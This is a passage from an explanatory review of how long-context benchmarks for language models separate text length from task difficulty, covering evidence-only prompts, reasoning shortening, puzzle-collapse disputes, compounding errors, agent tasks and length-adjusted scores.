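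They also tried a condition between the two settings, in which all the evidence was in one place within the long text. On logic and mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with grouped evidence than with scattered evidence. Since the text was the same length in both cases, this part of its drop in performance came from the evidence being scattered.

### Questions that models answer without the text

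The no-context setting can also be used to filter out questions that a model can answer from memory. In *100-LongBench*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave a model their reading questions without any text and removed those whose answers scored above a threshold. Qin and colleagues likewise removed questions that a screening model could answer without the context.

The result depends on which model screens the questions. Suppose that screening with an older model removes the 300 of 1,000 questions it can answer without the text. A newer model, trained on more data, might still answer 20% of the remaining 700 without the text. If reading the text lets each model answer half of the questions it couldn't answer otherwise, the older model will score 50% and the newer one 60%. The newer model will look better at reading long texts, although its advantage comes only from what it learned in training.

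Testers can avoid this by running the no-context setting on every model they evaluate and reporting the result beside the main score. They could instead keep only the questions that no model can answer without the text, but then each new model would shrink the test and change what earlier scores mean. Invented facts, like those in LongMemEval, are safer. Even so, a model that always answered "I don't know" would score 6% on LongMemEval, because 30 of the questions ask about things the user never mentioned.

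The filter also misses partial knowledge. If a question asks for the birthplace of a film's director, a model may know who directed the film but not where that person was born. The model fails without the text, so the question stays in the test, but with the text it only has to find one of the two facts.

Qin and colleagues also used the evidence-only setting to select questions. Where a collection did not mark the evidence, they used a search program to propose passages and kept a question only if a model answered it correctly from those passages in all three attempts. This strongly suggests that the passages are sufficient, but it doesn't show that all of them are necessary. It probably also makes the benchmark easier, because it removes questions that have complete evidence but require reasoning too hard for the checking model.

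### When choosing the evidence takes reasoning

The main objection to the evidence-only setting is that someone has already decided which passages matter. Sometimes that decision is most of the problem.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed around this difficulty. A sentence in a long text might place a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to recognise the sentence as evidence. A harder version asks about Saxony, the German state that includes Dresden, so the model has to make a further link. The question and the evidence share very few words, with an average overlap of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1.

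GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1's fell from 97.0% to 64.7% at 128,000 tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also varied how much the question helped the model find the sentence. The table shows the model's accuracy at 32,000 tokens.

| Question | Without answer options | With names as options |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, using the words of the evidence | 98.5% | – |
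| One link, such as Dresden | 56.2% | 93.1% |
| Two links, such as Saxony | 25.9% | 87.2% |

Offering the characters' names raised accuracy on two-link questions by 61 points. Guessing can't explain this, because the model would have had to guess correctly on 83% of the questions it otherwise missed. The names probably help because the model can look up each character and check what the text says about them. Connecting the opera house to Saxony after finding the sentence is much easier than starting from Saxony and searching for a sentence about an unknown landmark.

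An evidence-only version of this question would be almost worthless, because the model would receive one sentence that mentions only one character and could name that character without knowing anything about Saxony. The gap between the evidence-only and full-text scores would then partly reflect the reasoning that the test was designed to measure.

Small models still do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%.

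Some larger models have largely overcome the difficulty. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, put similar sentences into texts of up to a million characters and asked models to cite the lines they relied on. In one example, a sentence in the text says that Stuart is vegan, and the model is asked who can't eat brandade, a fish dish. Some texts also contained a second sentence supplying the linking fact. Gemini 3 Flash cited each of the two sentences more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5 at least 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main sentence 64.6% of the time and the linking sentence 21.4%.

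The low figure for the linking sentence is ambiguous, because a model that already knows what brandade contains doesn't need to read that sentence. The researchers therefore also tested linking sentences that contradicted general knowledge, so that the model had to rely on the text instead of its memory. Accuracy fell from 79% to 72% for the open model GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B, also an open model.

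Asking for citations also raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models' answers by 9 to 19 points in texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, although the request gave them no help in choosing which lines to cite. Like having models copy out the evidence before answering, it recovered some of the lost accuracy without anyone marking the evidence.

Questions that need several passages pose the same problem. *MuSiQue* (2021) builds such questions by chaining simple ones, so that the answer to one step identifies what to look for in the next. If the question is where a film's director was born, the biography with the answer may never mention the film.

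Search programs that rank passages by similarity to the question often fail to isolate the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues examined the ten highest-ranked passages from a collection of news articles for questions that each needed two to four facts. These passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but every needed fact for only 19%. For NoLiMa questions with a hidden link, the search had to return about 202,000 characters of a million-character text to include the evidence. The search program tested on GSM-∞ failed because the filler resembled the question as closely as the evidence did.

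A tester can weaken the objection by giving the model less help. One option is to keep the full text and mark the evidence in it, as *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* does in its oracle condition. The gain from marking then estimates how much performance the model loses when it has to choose the evidence itself, and the remaining gap between the marked text and the evidence alone estimates how much it loses because of the surrounding text. Another option is to supply the evidence with a few competing passages, so that the model still has to choose, but from a short text.

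### Questions that need less evidence than intended

Evidence labels can also include more text than a question needs. HotpotQA is a widely used collection of questions meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reasons in a single step. Its F1 score on HotpotQA was 67, about as good as the best multi-step models of the time. People who saw only some of the supposedly necessary paragraphs could still answer more than 80% of the questions.

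Min and colleagues give two reasons. Some questions ask for such a specific kind of thing that only one candidate in the text fits, and others rely on redundant facts. Suppose a question asks when the architect of a lighthouse died. If the text mentions only one architect's death, a reader can answer without learning who designed the lighthouse.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested models that process each sentence separately, so they can't combine facts across sentences. These models still solved many questions in HotpotQA and WikiHop, a similar dataset. A model given only the questions and answer options could also do well on WikiHop. Models could easily exploit multiple-choice versions of both datasets.

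This matters for newer tests because they reuse the old questions. Both 100-LongBench and the benchmark of Qin and colleagues include material from HotpotQA. If a question labelled as depth two has a shortcut, the tester overestimates its reasoning depth and how much evidence it needs.

Removing the filler can also create such shortcuts. If the prompt contains only the two evidence sentences from the boathouse example, the kitchen is the only room mentioned, so a model can answer "the kitchen" without connecting the sentences. With the full novel, it has many rooms to choose from. The evidence-only score may be higher because the question is easier, and the gap between the two scores would then overstate how much the long text hurts performance.

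A simple check is to remove one piece of evidence at a time. If the model still names the kitchen without the sentence about the key, its correct answer doesn't show two-step reasoning. Adding the sentence about the boat key in a green tin in the hall would make the shortcut less reliable, because the text would then mention a second room. MuSiQue addresses the problem when building the dataset, by selecting combinations of simple questions that require the model to connect the steps.

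### Systems that choose what to read

Many products use a search program or the model itself to select what the model reads, instead of supplying the full text or the marked evidence. The result depends on how well this selection works.

Wu and colleagues had people hold three to six conversations with ChatGPT and then ask it one of 97 questions in a new session. Using its memory feature, ChatGPT answered 57.7% of the questions correctly with GPT-4o and 71.1% with the smaller, weaker GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o scored 91.8% when it could read the same conversations directly. The researchers found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on.

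Search produces similar losses. When Banerjee and colleagues supplied the ten highest-ranked passages from their news collection, GPT-5 answered 60% of 50 questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. When given all the necessary articles and 20 others, about 241,000 characters on average, the models scored 86%, 82% and 78% respectively. This comparison favours the long text because it always contained the evidence, while the search program had to find it among 609 articles.

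Even when a search finds the passage with the answer, the other passages it returns can make the text harder for the model. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the answer passage in every text and changed only the others. Passages picked by a search program lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, and the difference grew with the number of passages.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model control its own reading. (This Zhang is not the lead author of *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*.) The method works as follows:

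1. A program stores the text outside the model's context, as a variable in a Python environment.
2. The model receives the text's length, a short excerpt and instructions for accessing the rest.
3. It writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send pieces to further model calls.
4. The environment stores the results and returns only a short part of any printed output to the model.
5. The model repeats this until it has an answer.

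The main model's context therefore stays small even when the text has millions of tokens. The context of each further call is limited too. In the theoretical models studied in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each step reads only the currently active part of the work.

The researchers tested the method on OOLONG, which requires a model to classify many entries and combine the results, and on OOLONG-Pairs, which requires it to compare pairs of entries. The recursion depth in the table is the number of levels of further calls and is unrelated to the reasoning depth of a question.

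| System | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| With code but no further calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursion depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursion depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

OOLONG-Pairs had only 20 questions and OOLONG 50, so small differences mean little, but the rise from 0.1 to 76.0 is large enough to matter. It doesn't measure how much 32,000 tokens harmed GPT-5, because the system both shortened what the model read and replaced part of its work with a more reliable procedure. Code can go through every pair without missing any, which accounts for much of the gain even with no further model calls.

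Results on short problems support this. On LongCoT-mini, a test of long reasoning, the method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. The logic score rose from 53.6% to 86.7%, but the mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding hints on how to divide up the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%.

The score therefore measures the whole system. In the OOLONG experiments, the further calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the label "GPT-5" in the table covers two models, a Python environment and a prompt. Changing the worked examples in that prompt changed the OOLONG score, and even examples unrelated to the task helped. On a search task with 6 to 11 million tokens, the system scored 91.3% at recursion depth 1, while the coding program OpenCode scored 94.0% with the same model by keeping the documents in a file. Neither result shows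 that GPT-5 can read millions of tokens at once, since the input was far larger than its context window.

To compare models, a tester can keep the rest of the system fixed and record what each call reads. Scoring questions separately by whether the system read all the evidence would then help locate the failures, although questions with easily found evidence may also be easier to answer. Even then, the comparison holds only for that system. When each model worked alone, GPT-5 scored 8 points higher on OOLONG than Qwen3-Coder, a large open model. At recursion depth 2, the gap was 30 points, because GPT-5 had improved to 56.5 while Qwen3-Coder had dropped to 26.0. The researchers traced Qwen3-Coder's losses at greater recursion depths to syntax errors in the code it wrote.

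## The text that the model writes itself

Everything a model writes joins its context, so fixing the prompt does not fix the context length. If the prompt has P tokens and the model has written R reasoning tokens, it produces the next token from a context of P + R tokens. Harder problems usually increase R. In *Reasoning Shift*, the open model Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 8,003 reasoning tokens on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 28,771 on the olympiad problems of IMOAnswerBench, with prompts that contained little more than the problems. The harder benchmark therefore added about 20,000 tokens of context, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the effect of difficulty, as a move down one column of the length-by-depth table would.

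The same prompt can also lead to very different context lengths in different models. In *TuringSpace* (2026), ten models attempted interactive spatial puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the ten, wrote 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 wrote 24,015 and solved 32% of the tasks.

### Longer prompts, shorter reasoning

In its main experiment, *Reasoning Shift* tested five reasoning models on the 400 problems of IMOAnswerBench under four conditions. The problem appeared alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, as the second turn of a chat that began with an unrelated problem, or with another problem in the same prompt. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens per problem in brackets.

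| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second turn | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | 67.8% (16,415) | 67.0% (17,404) | 62.4% (20,165) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | 67.0% (6,252) | 71.0% (7,530) | 52.8% (5,635) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (11,876) | 69.3% (19,831) | 64.0% (17,408) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% (23,090) | 80.3% (19,879) | 82.5% (21,693) | 67.0% (13,653) |
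| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | 70.8% (23,380) | 72.8% (30,421) | 65.0% (19,630) |

Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% fewer reasoning tokens after the Shakespeare text and scored 6.7 points lower. Every other model also reasoned less in every condition with added text, except Kimi K2 in the second turn. 64,000 tokens of mathematical lemmas and proofs had nearly the same effect on Qwen (68.0%, with 15,465 reasoning tokens), so the oddity of the filler is not the reason. On MATH-500, adding only a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen's reasoning by 18%.

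Most of the missing reasoning is the checking that follows a first answer. On MATH-500, the older Qwen3-32B first stated a possible answer after 797 tokens when given the problem alone and after 698 with added text. The reasoning after that answer shrank much more, from 2,624 tokens to 1,677. On easy problems, this may shorten the output without lowering accuracy. When the researchers ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each, accuracy dropped mainly on the medium and hard ones.

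A model might stop reasoning sooner because of how its solution happened to develop rather than because of the added text. To test this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. They kept the earlier reasoning the same and changed only the text before the problem. The model ended its reasoning within the new tokens in 21% of cases without added text, 26% with 128 tokens of added text and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, became less than half as common.

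The model's stated confidence changed in the same direction. Qwen3-32B gave its highest confidence rating to 41% of its partial solutions when the researchers removed the Shakespeare and to 85% of the same solutions with 16,000 tokens of it in place.

This is good evidence that added text makes Qwen3-32B stop checking sooner, but the result varies between models. Gemma 4 31B finished in 16.1% of cases both with and without the long text, although an earlier chat turn raised the share to 32.9%.

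### How much of the loss is lost effort

If added text shortens the reasoning and shorter reasoning lowers accuracy, then the amount of reasoning is a mediator, a step between the added text and the drop in accuracy. Part of the drop that seems to come from length then comes from the model reasoning less. This affects the remedy, because a model that only reasons too little may need a different setting or different training, while one that reasons badly amid long text needs less text.

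Let a(T, R) be a model's accuracy with T tokens of added text and R reasoning tokens. For Qwen3.5-27B, the total loss of 6.7 points is a(0, 28,771) − a(64,000, 16,415), and it splits into two parts:

- a(0, 28,771) − a(64,000, 28,771), the direct effect, which would remain if the model reasoned as much as before;
- a(64,000, 28,771) − a(64,000, 16,415), the indirect effect, which comes from the shorter reasoning.

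Both parts contain a(64,000, 28,771), which nobody has measured because the model doesn't reason that long after the Shakespeare plays. The researchers came closest when they took the reasoning the model wrote after the plays, added an instruction to check everything again, and let the model continue with the plays either still in the prompt or removed.

| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
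| After Shakespeare | 67.0% (6,252) | 67.8% (16,415) |
| Forced check, Shakespeare kept | 68.3% (8,058) | 68.5% (18,191) |
| Forced check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% (10,301) | 69.3% (19,865) |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7% (9,240) | 74.5% (28,771) |

With the plays in place, the check recovered 1.3 of Gemma's 5.7 lost points and 0.7 of Qwen's 6.7. These results don't show that the remaining loss is the direct effect. Qwen still wrote 37% fewer reasoning tokens than with the problem alone, so the check did not restore the missing reasoning. Reviewing a finished solution may also help less than checking along the way. The researchers forced the check only on solutions written after the Shakespeare. It might have raised the scores of the other solutions too, in which case some of the recovery has nothing to do with length. The differences are also small, since 0.7 points is about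 three problems.

Token counts are a poor measure of effort. A prompt demanding maximum thoroughness raised Qwen's accuracy after the Shakespeare text from 67.8% to 70.5%, although the model wrote slightly less. The same prompt made gpt-oss-120b write 14% more and lowered its accuracy from 64.0% to 61.8%.

Two other results suggest that a direct effect exists. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 3,711 reasoning tokens and scored 57.6% after the Shakespeare, while in a second chat turn it wrote 4,476 and scored 72.5%. Such a small difference in reasoning length is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference in accuracy. The researchers also trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text. After this training, its reasoning on MATH-500 was almost as long with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare as without them (2,806 tokens against 2,869),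 but its accuracy was still 2.3 points lower with the Shakespeare, compared with 3.1 points lower before the training.

Shorter reasoning can also have little effect on a model's score. In the second turn, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA-Diamond, and its score fell by less than one point.

### Answers too long to write down

A score can also fall because a model reaches its output limit, as happened to two models in ProLong. In *Reasoning Shift*, the limit was 80,000 tokens, and only Kimi K2 reached it, in fewer than 2% of its attempts.

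A dispute in 2025 concerned such limits. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made any size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, while the prompt hardly changes.

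The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to list every move. They solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but fewer near the point of collapse, although they could write up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

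*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out every move. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution takes 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so solutions to the largest puzzles could not fit within the models' output limits. In someone else's replication, a model cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

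Another objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple's grader counted the models' answers to these impossible versions as failures.

Apple's researchers removed the impossible puzzles and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They stood by their conclusion, for reasons that the objections do not fully answer:

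- At eight disks the list takes only about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. Lawsen's corrected calculation agrees that the collapse came well before the list became too long.
- With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. A model that had merely stopped early would have left a short list of correct moves.
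- Giving the models the solution procedure did not help, on Hanoi or on a puzzle about swapping checkers.
- In River Crossing, the models already failed with three pairs, which take 11 moves.

Lawsen's program test also has a weakness, because programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are standard teaching examples and a model can reproduce one from memory. The test shows that the models knew a procedure, while Apple's test measured whether they could carry it out.

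Later tests mostly rule out the output limit as the main cause of the Hanoi failures. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a 30,000-token limit never cut off an answer. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

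Their River Crossing results contradicted Apple's. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. Answer length is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

### Small errors over many steps

A long answer can fail without reaching any limit, because errors compound over the steps. As in the earlier length-by-depth example, a model with accuracy p per step, independent errors and no corrections completes t steps correctly with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, the probability of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the model fails almost two thirds of the time.

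If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete H = ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693. A small, constant error rate would also put the first error at about the same place however long the task was, so it is compatible with the early errors Apple reported. At 99% per move, a model would complete an eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle almost never.

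Real models depart from this baseline. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a deliberately easy task to measure how they do so. The prompt contained a list of common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or have to make its own plan.

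The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without reasoning tokens. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the chat went on, so a constant error rate explains only part of the loss.

A later turn has a longer context, which also contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. They varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the length of the history practically the same.

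- With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level. This part of the loss comes from length.
- As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

Larger models had less trouble with length. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their performance. These errors are a kind of competing text that the model writes itself, and a padding test would not reveal their effect.

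Qwen3 models that wrote reasoning tokens did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the chat did not keep the reasoning from earlier turns. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped Gemma 3 12B, which did not reason. This both shortens the context and removes old errors, so it is unclear which change helped.

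When the researchers put all the words into one turn and allowed reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A short test could hardly distinguish models with such similar per-step accuracies, even though GPT-5 could add about 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

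The assumption that all steps are equally hard matters as much as the average accuracy per step. If 98 of 100 steps are certain to succeed and the other two succeed half the time, the average is still 99%, but the chance of completing all 100 is 25%, compared with 37% if all steps were equally hard. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this pattern in Checkers Jumping, Apple's puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the solution strategy and asked for one move per call, with only the current position in the prompt, which removes both the growing context and the output limit.

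OpenAI's o4-mini almost never erred on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. It completed 14% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, which take 143 moves, and none with 12. Repeating each call and taking a vote raised these figures to 76% and 16%, but a vote cannot correct a move that the model usually gets wrong. Letting the model look eight moves ahead on such moves raised them to 100% and 56%. The difficult moves differed between models, so they are not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

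Voting works very well in the Tower of Hanoi, where errors were rare and evenly spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system made one move per call, voted on each move and discarded suspicious replies. The earlier collapse at eight disks was therefore a failure to carry out a long procedure in one go, and is not evidence that a model cannot handle a position from a larger puzzle.

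Accumulated error can even look like a sudden collapse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention add up over a task and spoil the answer once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the answer can go wrong. With two directions, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

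where c is the length of the task. The table compares this formula with independent errors, setting both to 50% at a length of 100.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

The second curve stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, even though the model's method is the same. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts and three models from 2025. The formula fitted most of the data well, while assuming independent errors gave a poor fit. However, the formula failed completely in one case, and a good fit can't establish the mechanism, since other processes could produce a similar curve.

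### Agents set their own length

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each action and result is added to the context, so the context's length depends on what the agent does, as in ProgramBench. Earlier errors also stay in the context. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, although such judgements are subjective.

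*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tried to separate length from depth in this setting. A coding agent gets a working web application, whose source code it cannot read, and a copy with some features missing. It has to restore the missing features by trying out the original and editing the copy. The restoration depth is the number of missing features in a chain where later features depend on earlier ones, such as logging in, creating a board and moving a card on it.

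From depth 1 to depth 8, the success rate of GPT-6 Astra fell from 100% to 64%, and that of Claude Opus 5 from 96% to 32%. Across all nine agents, the average success rate fell from 83.4% to 23.1% while the median prompt per step grew from 47,500 tokens to 107,500. Kim and colleagues checked in three ways whether the longer prompts explained the decline.

They first compared when context grew with when success fell. Context grew mostly up to depth 4 and changed little after that, but success kept falling. Next, they grouped runs by average prompt size per step. The table shows success rates at three of the eight depths.

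| Average prompt per step | Depth 1 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 33.3% | 23.1% |

Success falls with depth in every row. At any one depth, longer prompts went with slightly lower success, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.05. Subtracting each task's average length and average success from those of its runs changed the correlation to +0.11, so among attempts at the same task, the longer ones did slightly better.

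The second check has a hidden risk because it groups runs by something that happened during the run. In an invented case, neither depth nor length affects success, and one run in five goes badly at each of two depths. Runs that go well succeed 90% of the time and runs that go badly succeed 30% of the time, so the success rate is 78% at both depths.

| Type of run | Share at that depth | Success | Context |
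|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow task, smooth | 80% | 90% | Short |
| Shallow task, troubled | 20% | 30% | Long |
| Deep task, smooth | 80% | 90% | Long |
| Deep task, troubled | 20% | 30% | Long |

Among the runs with long contexts, the shallow ones are all troubled and succeed 30% of the time, while the deep ones still succeed 78% of the time. Deep tasks appear easier by 48 percentage points only because the tester selected runs by context length. Statisticians call this conditioning on a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Here the collider is context length, which both depth and trouble increase.

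Something similar may explain why depth seems to matter less in the bottom row of the ProgramDistill table, where success falls by 31 points, than in the top row, where it falls by 58. A depth-1 run with such long prompts is unusual and has probably gone wrong. But the top row exaggerates the effect of depth if agents give up early more often on deep tasks, because those runs fail with a short context.

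Centring within tasks avoids mixing easy tasks with hard ones, but it does not remove differences between agents. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 191 steps per run inspecting the applications, compared with 101 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. A thorough agent may thus have both a longer context and a better result, which could produce a positive correlation even if length itself harmed performance.

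The first check is the most convincing because it uses all the runs at each depth and doesn't select them by length. Length can explain little of the decline between depths 4 and 8, but reasoning depth is not the only other possible explanation. Between depths 1 and 8, the amount of code to restore grew about ninefold, and agents spent less effort on each feature. They took 34.6 steps per missing feature to inspect the original at depth 1, but only 8.5 at depth 8. As with the olympiad problems, reduced effort may explain part of the decline.

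In a stronger test, the tester would vary the length by adding unrelated tool output to the start of a randomly chosen half of the runs. The tester would then compare the two halves, including every run regardless of its final length. The difference would be the total effect of the added text, including any effect from making the agent check less.

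## Correcting for length in the statistics

Padding, shared texts and evidence-only prompts all require new runs of the model. A tester who has only existing scores can try to separate length from ability by calculation. The methods range from a single division to a regression over thousands of questions, and their assumptions can change which model ranks higher.

### Dividing by the base score

A model with a low score on long texts may simply be bad at the task. Yang and colleagues, who built 100-LongBench, therefore proposed LongScore, which expresses the change at a greater length as a share of the base score:

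LongScore = (S − B) / B

Here S is the score on the long version and B is the base score, the average of the scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. Those lengths were chosen because developers usually train a model on texts of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens before extending its context window. In the table, the long-text score is an average over five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Base score | Long-text score | Points lost | LongScore |
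|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | 18.4 | −31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | 17.6 | −31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | 7.7 | −17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | 8.3 | −29% |

The four models rank in the same order by long-text score as by base score. By LongScore, Qwen2.5-14B falls from first to last and Llama 3.1 8B rises from third to first. Someone choosing between those two for work on long documents should probably still take the Qwen model, which scored 4.4 points higher on long text. Developers can use LongScore to compare how well different methods of extending a context window preserve a model's ability when the methods have been tried on different models.

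Even for that purpose, the division can mislead, because a weak model solves mostly easy questions, which long texts may affect less. In an invented example, a test has 40 easy and 60 hard questions, and long texts make any model fail 10% of the easy questions it could otherwise solve and 40% of the hard ones. A weak model that solves only the easy questions falls from 40 to 36, a LongScore of −10%. A strong model that solves everything falls from 100 to 72, a LongScore of −28%. Length affects both models equally at each level of difficulty, but the strong model appears almost three times as sensitive to it. Comparing the models only on questions that both solve in the short version would avoid this.

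LongScore is also unstable when the base score is low, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. On a test of 100 questions, base scores of 80% and 20% both have a standard error of 4 points. If the true base score is 80% and the long score is 60%, measuring the base score 4 points too low or too high changes LongScore from −25% to about −21% or −29%. If the true base score is 20% and the long score is 15%, the same error changes it from −25% to about −6% or −38%.

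When scores are averaged over lengths, the ranking of models can also depend on the longest texts. Yang and colleagues applied LongScore to published RULER results and found that Yi 34B (−7.5%) held up better than Llama 3.1 70B (−8.6%). If only texts of up to 64,000 tokens are counted, the order reverses, with averages of −5.1% for Yi and −3.0% for Llama.

They also argue that LongScore distinguishes models more clearly than raw scores do. On HELMET, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash differ by 1.8 points in average long-text score and by 3.1 in LongScore. But both base scores are close to 60%, and dividing by 0.6 multiplies every difference by about 1.7, including differences due to chance, so the larger gap is not stronger evidence that the models differ.

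### Effective length

Another common summary is the effective length, the greatest length at which a model still reaches some pass mark. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets the mark at 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on texts of 4,000 tokens. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues), the test whose questions share few words with the evidence, uses a relative mark. A model passes if it keeps at least 85% of its own base score, so GPT-4o, with a base score of 99.3%, needs 84.4%.

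The choice between a fixed and a relative mark matters a great deal. The last column of the table gives the results of applying the 85% rule to RULER's scores, with the score at 4,000 tokens as the base score.

| Model | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 128,000 tokens | Effective length, fixed mark | Effective length, relative mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWM 7B | 82.3% | 65.0% | Under 4,000 | 16,000 |
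| GradientAI Llama 3 70B | 95.1% | 72.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| GLM4 9B | 94.7% | 83.1% | 64,000 | At least 128,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 66.6% | 64,000 | 64,000 |

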